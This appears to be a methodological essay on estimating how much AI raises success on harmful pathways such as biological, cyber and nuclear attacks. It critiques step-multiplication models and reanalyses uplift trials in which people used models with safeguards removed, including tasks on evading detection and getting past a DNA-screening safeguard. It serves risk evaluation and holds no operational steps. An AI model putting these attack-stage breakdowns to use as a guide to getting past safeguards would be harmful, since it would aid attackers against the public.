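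AI assistance could increase or reduce the number of results that pass a step's test but have a flaw that ruins them later. A chatbot might raise the pass rate at a step from 40% to 80% by helping people meet the test's criteria. If every additional passing result has such a flaw, the uplift ratio would be 2 at that step and 1 on the pathway. A chatbot that helped people find hidden flaws could substantially raise success on the pathway without raising the pass rate at the step.

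Prepared starting points can also make a later step harder than it would be in practice. Someone who has spent weeks inside a simulated network knows its layout, and someone who has made a product knows where the process went slightly wrong. A participant who starts halfway lacks this knowledge. To measure the net effect, evaluators can run the later step twice, once from prepared material and once from participants' own results. The same people should do both, because participants who have results of their own are likely to be more able than those who don't.

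### Help that spans several steps

A failure at the fourth step may come from a mistake at the second. Completing a pathway therefore includes finding the mistake, going back and deciding what to change. It also includes choosing an initial plan that suits the available skills and equipment. A test of one step from a sound starting point has no earlier mistakes to find and no plan to choose, so it doesn't measure any help AI gives with either.

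If a pathway has five steps and each succeeds 60% of the time on the first attempt, the whole pathway succeeds 7.8% of the time without retries. Suppose AI does not improve first attempts but lets actors diagnose half of their failures and retry those steps once, again with a 60% chance of success. Each step's success rate rises to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the pathway's rises to 19.3%, or 2.5 times the baseline. Testing only first attempts at each of the five steps would show no uplift.

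The size of this effect is an empirical question, and the effect can be negative. An assistant that recommends an unsuitable plan on the first day harms every later step, even if its advice on each one is good. An evaluator can test diagnosis by planting a fault in the starting material and comparing how often people with and without AI trace it to its source. This takes fewer resources than running the whole pathway. Planning is harder to isolate because a bad plan may not fail until much later.

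### Missing steps and unnecessary ones

The series model overestimates success when evaluators leave out a required step, unless every actor completes that step. Evaluators tend to concentrate on work they can reproduce safely in a laboratory or on a simulated network, so they are more likely to leave out acquiring restricted materials, avoiding attention for months, and combining different people's results.

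Omitting a step distorts the percentage-point gain more than the ratio. Suppose the evaluator in the three-step example, where AI raised pathway success from 4% to 7.2%, had forgotten an acquisition step that 10% of actors complete. The true rates would be 0.4% and 0.72%. The ratio would still be 1.8 under the same assumptions as before, but the gain would fall from 3.2 percentage points to about 0.3. A developer estimating additional attacks therefore needs a complete list of steps, including those AI doesn't affect.

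Some evaluations deliberately omit part of the pathway. Anterola and colleagues draw on a cyber range with a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The range fixes the route of initial access to keep results comparable, so its completion rate cannot replace an estimate of how often real attackers would find a way in.

Counting an optional step as required makes the pathway look harder than it is, because the product then includes the probability of a step that actors can skip. Disagreement over which steps were necessary became part of a long argument about nuclear terrorism.

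### Twenty hurdles to a nuclear bomb

In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology), international relations scholar John Mueller lists 20 barriers that a terrorist group must overcome in sequence to build a nuclear weapon from stolen material. Many have little to do with physics. For example, the group must corrupt insiders who might betray it, recruit skilled people without arousing suspicion, and keep a workshop secret for months. If the group has a 50% chance at each barrier, which Mueller considers very generous, its chance of overcoming all 20 is less than one in a million. If its chance at each barrier is one in three, its overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion.

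Mueller rightly rejects the argument that a bomb is likely because no single obstacle is impossible to overcome, but his numbers depend almost entirely on the probability he assumes for each barrier. If the chance of overcoming each of the same 20 barriers is 90%, the chance of success is 12%, more than 100,000 times higher than at 50%. A group that has already overcome 15 of them probably had unusual skill, money or luck, so 50% may be far too low for the last five even if it is too high for the first.

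In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Graham Allison (2009) replied that Mueller had misunderstood probabilistic risk assessment in his calculation, which had already appeared in earlier work. Allison argued that a group would have to complete some of the steps before trying to acquire material, so the probability of those steps during the attempt was 100%. He considered other steps unnecessary, such as having a technically sophisticated team waiting in the target country. He also questioned Mueller's assumption that the owners of stolen material would notice the loss, because nobody had reported the material missing in any of 18 known trafficking cases.

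The objection about unnecessary steps is strong. If an actor has a 50% chance of passing each of the 20 barriers, removing ten would raise the chance of success from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The point about steps completed beforehand depends on when the attempt begins. Recruitment is certain for a group that already has its team, but not for one deciding whether to start. The evaluator can use either starting point, provided they count attempts from that same moment.

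The two sides disagreed even though both multiplied probabilities. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, also used an event tree. According to Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Bunn estimated a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over a decade. One input was a 20% chance that a group seeking nuclear material on the black market would obtain it. Bunn had two past groups as evidence, neither of which had succeeded, and acknowledged this limitation.

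Downes and Hobbs find that published estimates differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Mueller's one in three billion to Allison's more than one in two. They present both as annual probabilities, but Mueller's figure is for a single attempt and Allison's is for a decade. Converting Allison's to an annual rate gives about 7%, which narrows the gap by roughly one order of magnitude. No plausible number of attempts per year would account for the rest.

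Downes and Hobbs conclude that the data are too sparse to produce a meaningful number, and that such models are better used to organize thinking and locate disagreements. AI evaluators are in a better position because they can measure success at many steps with proxy tasks, but they have much less evidence about who would try, which route they would choose and whether anyone would notice them.

### Actors who change course

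Engineers developed event trees for machines, which don't adapt to safeguards as people do. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination. Downes and Hobbs cite research which found that these attacks killed as many civilians. A model of the hijacking pathway alone would have shown a large reduction in harm from the detectors.

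The Department of Homeland Security's assessment had this weakness throughout its 17-stage tree. Experts assigned fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions as well as to events outside the terrorists' control, so the probability that terrorists would choose an agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that it was far deadlier than they had thought. The National Research Council argued that the analysis should calculate the probabilities of an adversary's decisions rather than take them as inputs. It advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults.

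In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the Council proposed a decision tree as one remedy. Events the attacker cannot control, such as interdiction, keep their probabilities. Wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst works backwards from the possible outcomes and selects the branch with the greatest expected damage. Another proposal also includes the defender's choices. The defender invests first, the attacker observes the investment and picks the best remaining attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The Council also recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and look for their own ways to succeed.

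The Council's model assumes the worst case, an attacker who always finds the most damaging option, and the Council describes the model as very conservative. Real groups misjudge their options or stay with what they know. Mueller quotes a memo from an al Qaeda laptop that advised members to "make use of that which is available". The true risk probably lies between the estimates of a model in which attackers never adapt and one in which they adapt perfectly.

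Suppose an actor can follow either of two pathways, with success rates of 4% and 3%, and AI raises the second rate to 9% without changing the first. An evaluator who tests only the first pathway finds no uplift, although the actor could more than double the chance of success by switching to the second. As with alternative routes through a single step, closing the first pathway would still leave the actor with a 9% chance. An actor who cannot complete the planned attack may also cause some smaller harm with what the earlier steps produced. An evaluation that scores only full completion would record that outcome as a failure.

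### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for the habit of making an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum, describes how someone lists the stages an outcome requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. This method can allegedly make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that later happen.

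The leading example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Two more at 50% would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 75%. According to the wiki article, 2% might have been a reasonable forecast in advance. The likelier mistake was to assume that Trump would be as weak a candidate at the fifth stage as at the first, when a candidate who had passed four stages would have proved much stronger. Multiplying success rates averaged over able and weak actors goes wrong for the same reason, because the actors who pass the early steps are more likely to be the able ones.

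Yudkowsky adds that people overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage and avoid assigning extreme probabilities. An expert who gives a step a 50% chance might give each of its three parts 70% when asked about them separately, which implies 34% for the step. Sceptics also have a motive to list more stages. He recommends against using the method at all.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended his estimate of the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Yudkowsky had criticized. He said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and saw no significant alternative route. He accepted that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. He also admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure.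 But he thought that listing the steps helps people avoid excessive optimism about plans. He noted that businesses use the same method to estimate what share of potential customers will complete a purchase, and do fairly well.

The business comparison supports Kaufman only where evaluators have similar data. A company can measure the conditional rates by counting how many customers reach each stage and how many of those continue. Evaluators who test each step with a different group have no such counts, and all of Yudkowsky's objections apply to rates that experts guess. Still, one election forecast and one disputed estimate are weak evidence for abandoning the method. Evaluators can check their estimates by asking experts for the probability of the whole pathway as well as its steps, then asking again with fewer, broader steps. If the answers differ widely, how the evaluators divided the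 pathway is affecting the result.

### Direction and remedy

Several of these errors can affect the same estimate, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The directions of error given below assume that the evaluator multiplies step success rates that were measured or estimated separately.

| Error | Direction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same actors are good at every step | Success too low; uplift can be too high | Test the same people on several steps, or multiply within each type of actor |
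| Actors good at one step are poor at another | Success too high for individuals | Test the same people on several steps, and test teams |
| Actors can retry a step | Success usually too low; uplift can err either way | Allow repeated attempts within realistic limits on time, money and exposure |
| Hidden flaws cause later failures | Success too high; uplift can err either way | Have participants continue with their own results |
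| The list omits a required step | Success and percentage-point gain too high | Check the list with people who know the whole pathway, and estimate steps that tests cannot cover |
| The list includes an optional step | Success too low | Ask whether an actor who skipped the step could still finish |
| Actors switch routes or goals | Overall success too low; safeguards look too effective | Let testers choose their route, model attackers' choices and score partial harm |
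| AI helps with planning and diagnosis across steps | Uplift too low if the help is good, too high if it misleads | Plant earlier faults, test neighbouring steps together or run the whole pathway |
| Experts avoid extreme probabilities | Success usually too low when there are many steps | Ask about the whole pathway too, and repeat the estimate with fewer steps |

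## Measuring each step separately

Per-step evaluation produces the success rates that evaluators put into the series model. An evaluator works with experts on the harm to list the steps, then finds the likely bottleneck. The evaluator next chooses a proxy task, fixes its starting state and defines success. An AI-assisted group and a baseline group attempt the task, and the evaluator reports the results for each step with their uncertainty.

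### Listing the steps

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, began with a draft outline of an attack using bacteria and asked ten biosecurity specialists to correct it. The corrected outline has nine categories, divided into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Several categories, such as choosing a target and avoiding the authorities, have little to do with biology.

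The specialists rated each task as essential or only helpful, which guards against counting optional steps as required. They also judged how much AI might help, from not at all to extensively. Seven specialists and eight non-specialists then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on the tasks. At least three people wrote questions for each task, and five did for the tasks where the specialists expected AI to help most. The researchers removed duplicates, questions about terrorism in general, and questions that people could easily answer without AI, which left 1,361.

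The ratings are experts' predictions of where AI will help, and the paper does not measure uplift at any step. Tasks rated as promising received more question writers, so a task that the specialists underrated received less scrutiny. Removing easy questions makes the set more sensitive to differences between AI and a search engine, but it also exaggerates the uplift ratio. Suppose a task requires ten answers, and a search engine easily finds six. If people find one of the other four without AI and three with it, the uplift ratio is 3 on the remaining questions but only 1.3 on the whole task (nine answers against seven).

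In cybersecurity, real attacks are common enough for evaluators to work from records. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past incidents, and selected seven representative types of attack. Records show what attackers do, which experts can get wrong, but omit routes that no one has tried because they were too difficult before AI.

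### Finding the likely bottleneck

Evaluators don't know the success rate of every step before testing, so they need another way to find the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues used estimates of time and money. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to find weaknesses, what a typical Google security expert without AI tools would need to repeat 13 well-known attacks. Each participant estimated the working days and expenses for every phase of two attacks, then compared estimates with a colleague or received a colleague's comments. The researchers counted any phase that needed at least a tenth of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck.

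| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The threshold is so low that if all seven phases cost the same, each would make up 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. The averages also depend on a few cases. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the share for the "actions on objectives" phase falls from 18% to 11%.

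A phase's cost doesn't reliably predict how likely attackers are to fail at it. Almost anyone with enough resources may complete an expensive phase, while most attackers may fail at a low-cost one. All 13 cases in the survey got far enough to become well known, so the survey has no information about where other attackers gave up. A novice may also be stuck for weeks on a task that takes a Google expert an afternoon.

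Asking experts or estimating costs takes little time and requires no test participants. In a small pilot, about ten people from the population of interest try each step without AI. This takes longer but provides actual success rates. Ten people are enough to distinguish a step that nearly everyone completes from one that almost nobody completes.

### Choosing a proxy task

Written questions are the cheapest proxy and can cover any step, including those too dangerous to perform, but they test only whether someone knows what to do. Computer tasks test whether a person or agent can produce a working result, and they can closely resemble the real step when that step is done on a computer. Physical steps need hands-on work with a harmless substitute, which is the most expensive kind of test.

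*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) contains three computer tasks that match steps on a possible route to a hazardous piece of DNA. One is a design task, one requires getting past a safeguard, and one requires writing code for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues recommend matching tasks to steps because evaluators can then combine the results to estimate success on a whole pathway. They acknowledge that their three tasks leave out other steps.

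Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory, using a harmless procedure. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, wrote the robot's instructions, and the procedure worked in all three attempts, which was better than the results in simulation. In the laboratory, an assistant passed error messages back to the model until the code ran. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its own work in the simulation. With a little routine help, the model seems able to do more than the simulated task showed, but three attempts are too few to measure the difference.

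The usual proxy in cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a person or agent must break into a deliberately weakened system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Many of these challenges test a single skill, such as breaking a code or exploiting a faulty website. Scoring is simple because the contestant either finds the flag or does not. But contestants know that a weakness exists, usually face only one machine, and rarely have to hide from defenders. Simulated attacks on whole networks remove some of these simplifications.

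For their bottleneck phases, Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs. Keeping challenges private matters because published solutions can end up in a model's training data. They tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on writing malicious software, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities.

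The differences between skills will be of interest for longer than the total, because evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion, where this model did best. But the evidence for these differences is thin. If the 6% is one success in 16, its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 30%. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it measured the model's ability, not the uplift it would give an attacker.

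### Fixing the starting state

The meaning of a step's score depends on where the participant starts. Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges from 2024, divides each challenge into subtasks, which are intermediate questions leading towards the flag. An agent that never finds the flag can still earn credit for the subtasks it solves. These scores measure each step separately if the evaluator supplies the correct answer to each subtask before setting the next, but they measure progress through an end-to-end test if the agent has to continue with its own answers.

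A starting state can also include the help that AI would have provided. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In one set, a six-part virology exercise, every participant received the research paper describing the method. Novices averaged 58% without AI and 53% with it, and this was the only set on which AI did not help.

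Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to find the right literature, where AI might have helped most. Alternatively, AI may be less useful on long tasks with connected parts. The exercise had only about 15 participants and accidentally omitted an instruction, so the result cannot show which explanation is right. To avoid this problem, an evaluator should supply the products of earlier steps but leave participants to find whatever knowledge the current step requires.

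How good the starting material should be depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Perfect material gives an upper limit on what people could achieve at the step. Material with typical flaws gives a better estimate of how often they would succeed in practice, but someone first has to find out which flaws are typical.

### Defining success

A step should count as successful if its result is good enough for the next step to use, which favours a pass mark over an average score. On some of their tests, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the participant selected every true statement and no false ones. They also counted how many changes a wrong answer needed to become correct. The all-or-nothing score is closer to a probability of success, but the number of changes needed can show improvement among participants who still fail.

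Liu and colleagues prefer a program to human graders because it is fast and scores every attempt by the same rules. But a program checks only what its designer thought to include, so a result can pass despite a flaw nobody anticipated. Expert graders can recognize unexpected solutions and mistakes, but they may disagree with one another and cannot mark thousands of attempts.

Evaluators must also decide how to count refusals. Zhang and colleagues gave models zero when they refused parts of the virology exercise, whereas Liu and colleagues corrected their scores for refusals. Counting refusals as failures measures how the model performs for its users, while excluding them shows what it could do if someone removed or got past its safeguards. A developer that wants to know whether a model needs safeguards should exclude refusals, because otherwise it may mistake them for a lack of capability.

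### Running the two groups

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study in which small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible. They had no comparison group that used only the internet, so they could not show how much the chatbots had added.

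OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports the trial behind Walsh's calculation of expected deaths. This trial did include such a group. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither change was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is mainly of historical interest. The trial's design is still useful because it separated experts from students and scored each of the five stages.

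Zhang and colleagues gave their participants much more time, up to 13 hours on the longest exercise, and a choice of 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. For the coding tasks, 47 people with technical backgrounds were each assigned to one of these two conditions.

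When people alternate between working with AI and without it, each person is compared with themselves, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But what they learn from AI on one question may help them answer the next without it, which would make the measured uplift too small. Using separate groups avoids this but takes more people, because small groups are more likely to differ in ability by chance.

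Novices with AI did much better than novices without it on most tests. They averaged 28% rather than 5% on a virology troubleshooting test, and 41% rather than 10% on a test about practical work with human pathogens. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, but they had more time. On these tests, novices had up to 90 minutes for a question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

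The models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology methods, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The two scored the same on the pathogen test, and the novices beat even the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Where the model alone did better, the novices would have improved their scores by copying its answers. The measured uplift therefore partly reflects how well these people used AI in 2025, and people with more practice could gain more. Evaluators can reduce this problem by training participants to use the models before the test.

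The human baseline needs as much care, because a short time limit lowers people's scores and makes an AI system look more impressive than it would against people working at their own pace. Liu and colleagues tested both models and experienced biologists who could program on three tasks, and gave the biologists up to five hours for each. The biologists' average scores were only 33%, 22% and 20%. They spent 175 hours on about 35 attempts, close to the limit on average, so some may have run out of time.

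### Reporting each step

A useful report gives the number of people in each group who attempted the step and the number who succeeded, plus the ratio and difference of the success rates with confidence intervals. On the design task from *ABC-Bench*, novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues averaged 78% with AI and 17% without. These averages would fit seven successes in nine attempts with AI and one in six without. If those were the counts, the 95% confidence intervals would be 40% to 97% with AI and 0.4% to 64% without. AI probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

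The main result from Zhang and colleagues is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the ratio of success rates was nearer 3.5. The two ratios are close when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. For a rise from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio is 4 but the ratio of success rates is only 1.6. Using the odds ratio in the series model would greatly exaggerate the uplift.

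The number of people also affects how to interpret the interval, because the same ten people gave all the answers on six of the eight sets of tasks. Some participants had experience evaluating language models. The trial gives good evidence that AI helped these people across many questions, but weaker evidence about how much it would help novices in general.

Testing many steps also raises the chance of a false positive. OpenAI measured five kinds of performance at five stages for two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, two or three would appear significant by chance even if GPT-4 had no effect. Evaluators can avoid this by naming the main comparison in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison.

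Pooling the steps into one score is a poor solution. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model may fail three-quarters of a benchmark's questions and still be dangerous if the quarter it answers correctly covers everything needed for one task. A model that correctly answers a quarter of the questions on every task would get the same score but might be no use for any of them.

### Tests that models have outgrown

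A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. Two of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* are saturated for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly on the robot task in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on the design task, but its score covers only the problems it attempted, and it refused more than half. Models did worst on the safeguard task, which has no published method to follow, and several refused it altogether.

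Perfect scores can look more certain than they are. Liu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the observed results, which gives an interval of zero width when every result is a success. But ten successes in ten independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

A saturated test still shows that a model can do the task, but a developer needs a harder one to detect further progress. Even when models saturate a test on their own, people using them may still score lower, as Zhang and colleagues' novices did. This gap matters less for steps that an agent can carry out by itself, because an attacker can leave the work to the agent.

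### Advantages over testing the whole pathway

Testing a hard step separately yields more data from the same number of people. In the earlier pathway whose fifth step had a 5% success rate, about 22 of every 100 people would reach that step and about one would complete it. In a separate test, all 100 would start at the fifth step, and about five would complete it.

Tests without human participants are also easy to repeat. Once Liu and colleagues had built their tasks and collected the human baseline, they could run a new model ten times and score it automatically. A developer can run the same tests on each version of a model and notice a change long before it could organize another human trial.

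Results for separate steps help defenders decide where to focus. Rodriguez and colleagues inferred from their model's relatively high scores on evasion that AI might help intruders stay hidden after breaking in, which suggested giving more attention to the later phases of an attack. A single completion rate for the whole pathway would not have shown that the model did relatively well on evasion.

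Separate tests are also safer, because no participant practises the complete sequence and different teams can hold the materials for different steps. Even a list of steps can be sensitive. Ackerman and colleagues published their categories and elements but restrict the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users, because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

### The call for whole-chain analysis

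Peppin and colleagues argue that success at one step is weak evidence about the risk of an attack. In biology, most studies had tested access to information, which is usually needed early. Someone who knows what to do must still obtain materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work and release the agent. They knew of no study that had measured how better information affects success at these later stages. They call for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would examine how AI interacts with every stage.

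Peppin and colleagues' argument about evidence has held up less well than their argument about method. In 2024 they concluded that chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. They relied partly on trials that had found no significant uplift, including OpenAI's, but a trial of that size could easily have missed a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large uplift with newer models on written and computer-based tasks. Their participants never entered a laboratory, though, so the trial did not supply the link that Peppin and colleagues had identified as missing, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect on physical work an urgent open question.

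An evaluator could analyze the whole pathway without an end-to-end test by measuring the steps that are safe to reproduce, estimating the others from expert judgment or past cases, and stating the source of each number. This would answer the complaint that evaluators ignore most of the pathway, but it would not capture mistakes that pass from one step to the next or AI help with planning across several steps.

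### Whether one bottleneck test can be enough

A defender of per-step testing can reply that testing the whole pathway is sometimes unnecessary, because in the series model a very low success rate at one required step limits the success rate of the whole pathway. Suppose 200 novices attempt a required step with the best available AI, sound starting material and as much time as a real attacker would have. If none succeeds, the true success rate for that step is probably below 1.5%, in which case fewer than 1.5% of similar novices could complete the pathway, however much AI helped them with the other steps.

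Peppin and colleagues reason similarly when they argue that the need for laboratory skills keeps the likelihood of an attack low. If those skills are the real barrier, a test of laboratory work with AI help, like the 2025 trial with novices, is more informative than another test of written plans.

A bottleneck test gives only an upper limit on success across the whole pathway. If 60% of the novices complete the step with AI, anywhere from zero to 60% could complete the whole pathway, so the evaluator also needs to know about the other steps. Even a result of zero would show only that the absolute chance of success is small. AI could still multiply that chance several times by helping at other steps, which would matter if very many people tried.

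The limit also holds only if the test is at least as favourable to participants as a real attempt. Participants need the strongest model an attacker could get, with its safeguards off if attackers could remove them, and practice in using it. They must also be able to retry as often as an attacker could and start with material no worse than attackers would produce for themselves. If the test falls short in any of these ways, real attackers could do better than the participants did.

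The hardest condition to establish is that attackers cannot avoid the step. A novice who fails at laboratory work might recruit someone skilled, pay a company that does not know the purpose, or choose an attack that needs less laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues test skills from several bottlenecks and plan to update their list as attackers adapt, which is better than relying on a single test when many routes exist. A single test is more convincing when the specialists who listed the steps have looked for ways around the bottleneck and found none that a novice could follow.

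## Measuring the whole pathway in biology

Written and computer-based tests cannot settle whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. The largest public attempt to find out comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 had the internet and AI, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five without it.

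### How the trial worked

The researchers counted people as novices if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having little hands-on experience. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and had them choose supplies from an inventory that included items they did not need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

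The AI group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using such models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet group, which prevents most of the AI use that would contaminate the baseline. Four of the 76 participants in that group admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

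Participants first had to show they could measure small volumes of liquid accurately, or spend ten days trying. The core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. A fifth task, measuring an amount of RNA, was outside the core sequence. The researchers chose a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this virus as generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

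### Four completions against five

The completion rate was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet group, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut completion by about three-quarters, multiplied it by 2.6, or done anything in between. If one more person had finished in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the ratio would have been 1.23.

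The trial is more informative about the change in percentage points than about the relative change. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. A gain of ten points is therefore unlikely for similar people given the same models and eight weeks, but a low success rate could still double.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, many more than did. Given how few people in the internet group finished, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that AI had no effect.

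All the main tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvement. For cell culture, the task where AI seemed to help most clearly, the one-sided p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A two-sided test, which can also detect worse performance, would give about 0.1. A one-sided test suits someone worried only about increased danger, but it cannot show that an assistant misled its users.

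Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded at cell culture, a significant difference on the same one-sided test (p = 0.025). But this comparison excludes people after random assignment, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. The result supports the idea that AI helped with cell culture but does not prove it.

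### What the task results would have predicted

An evaluator who had seen only the results for each task would have expected AI to raise completion. The counts below are inferred from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 |
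| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 |
| All three | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

Multiplying the three task ratios gives 1.62, about twice the observed ratio. Multiplying the success rates predicts that 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the AI group would finish, which is about one person in the internet group and one or two in the AI group. These predictions are far too low for both groups and wrongly put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues do not report these predictions or the corrections that follow, which are arithmetic on the trial's data.

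Part of the error comes from counting cell culture twice. The trial required participants to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the 11.8% and 18.2% are already rates for the two tasks together. The evaluator should multiply them only by the cloning rates.

| Calculation | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all three task rates | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.62 |
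| Count cell culture once | 2.2% | 2.8% | 1.30 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The corrected figures are still too low because the people who succeeded at virus production were also more likely to succeed at cloning. In the internet group, five of the nine who produced virus also completed cloning, compared with nine of the other 67. In the AI group, the figures were four of 14 and eight of 63. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, an overlap at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time in the internet group and about 14% of the time in the AI group, so the evidence of a link is weaker in the AI group.

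Ability probably explains some of the overlap, as the series model's errors would suggest. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture. Attendance also explains some of it. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, four passed cell culture, one passed virus production and none passed cloning. Among the 128 regular attenders, the gap between predicted and actual completion rates is narrower, but it remains. Multiplying their cloning and virus production rates predicts completion rates of 3.1% without AI and 3.8% with it, while the actual rates were 7.8% and 6.3%.

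When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they allowed for correlation, but apparently only between cell culture and virus production. That assumption raised the completion rate they expected without AI from 13% to 18.8%. In the trial itself, everyone who produced virus had to pass cell culture, and the overlap that mattered was between virus production and cloning. An evaluator planning a similar trial could estimate such overlaps from a pilot in which the same people attempt all the tasks.

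### Why the ratio fell below one

The chain rule gives the correct rate for the whole pathway when each task's pass rate is calculated among the people who passed the earlier tasks. In the internet group, 55.3% passed cell culture, 21.4% of those produced virus, and 55.6% of those completed cloning, which multiplies to 6.6%. In the AI group, the rates were 68.8%, 26.4% and 28.6%, which multiply to 5.2%. The AI group's first two rates were 1.25 and 1.23 times the internet group's, but its third was about half.

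That third comparison is between five of nine people in the internet group and four of 14 in the AI group. A gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance more than a third of the time. If the AI group's virus producers had completed cloning at the internet group's rate, about eight of them would have finished all three tasks instead of four, and the ratio would have been 1.54. So the apparent contradiction between the task results and the completion rate depends on about four people.

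There could also be a real cause. Some less able participants may have got through cell culture and virus production with AI's help but then failed at cloning, where AI seems to have been least useful. The participants who produced virus would then have been less able on average in the AI group than in the internet group. The trial is too small to distinguish this effect from luck.

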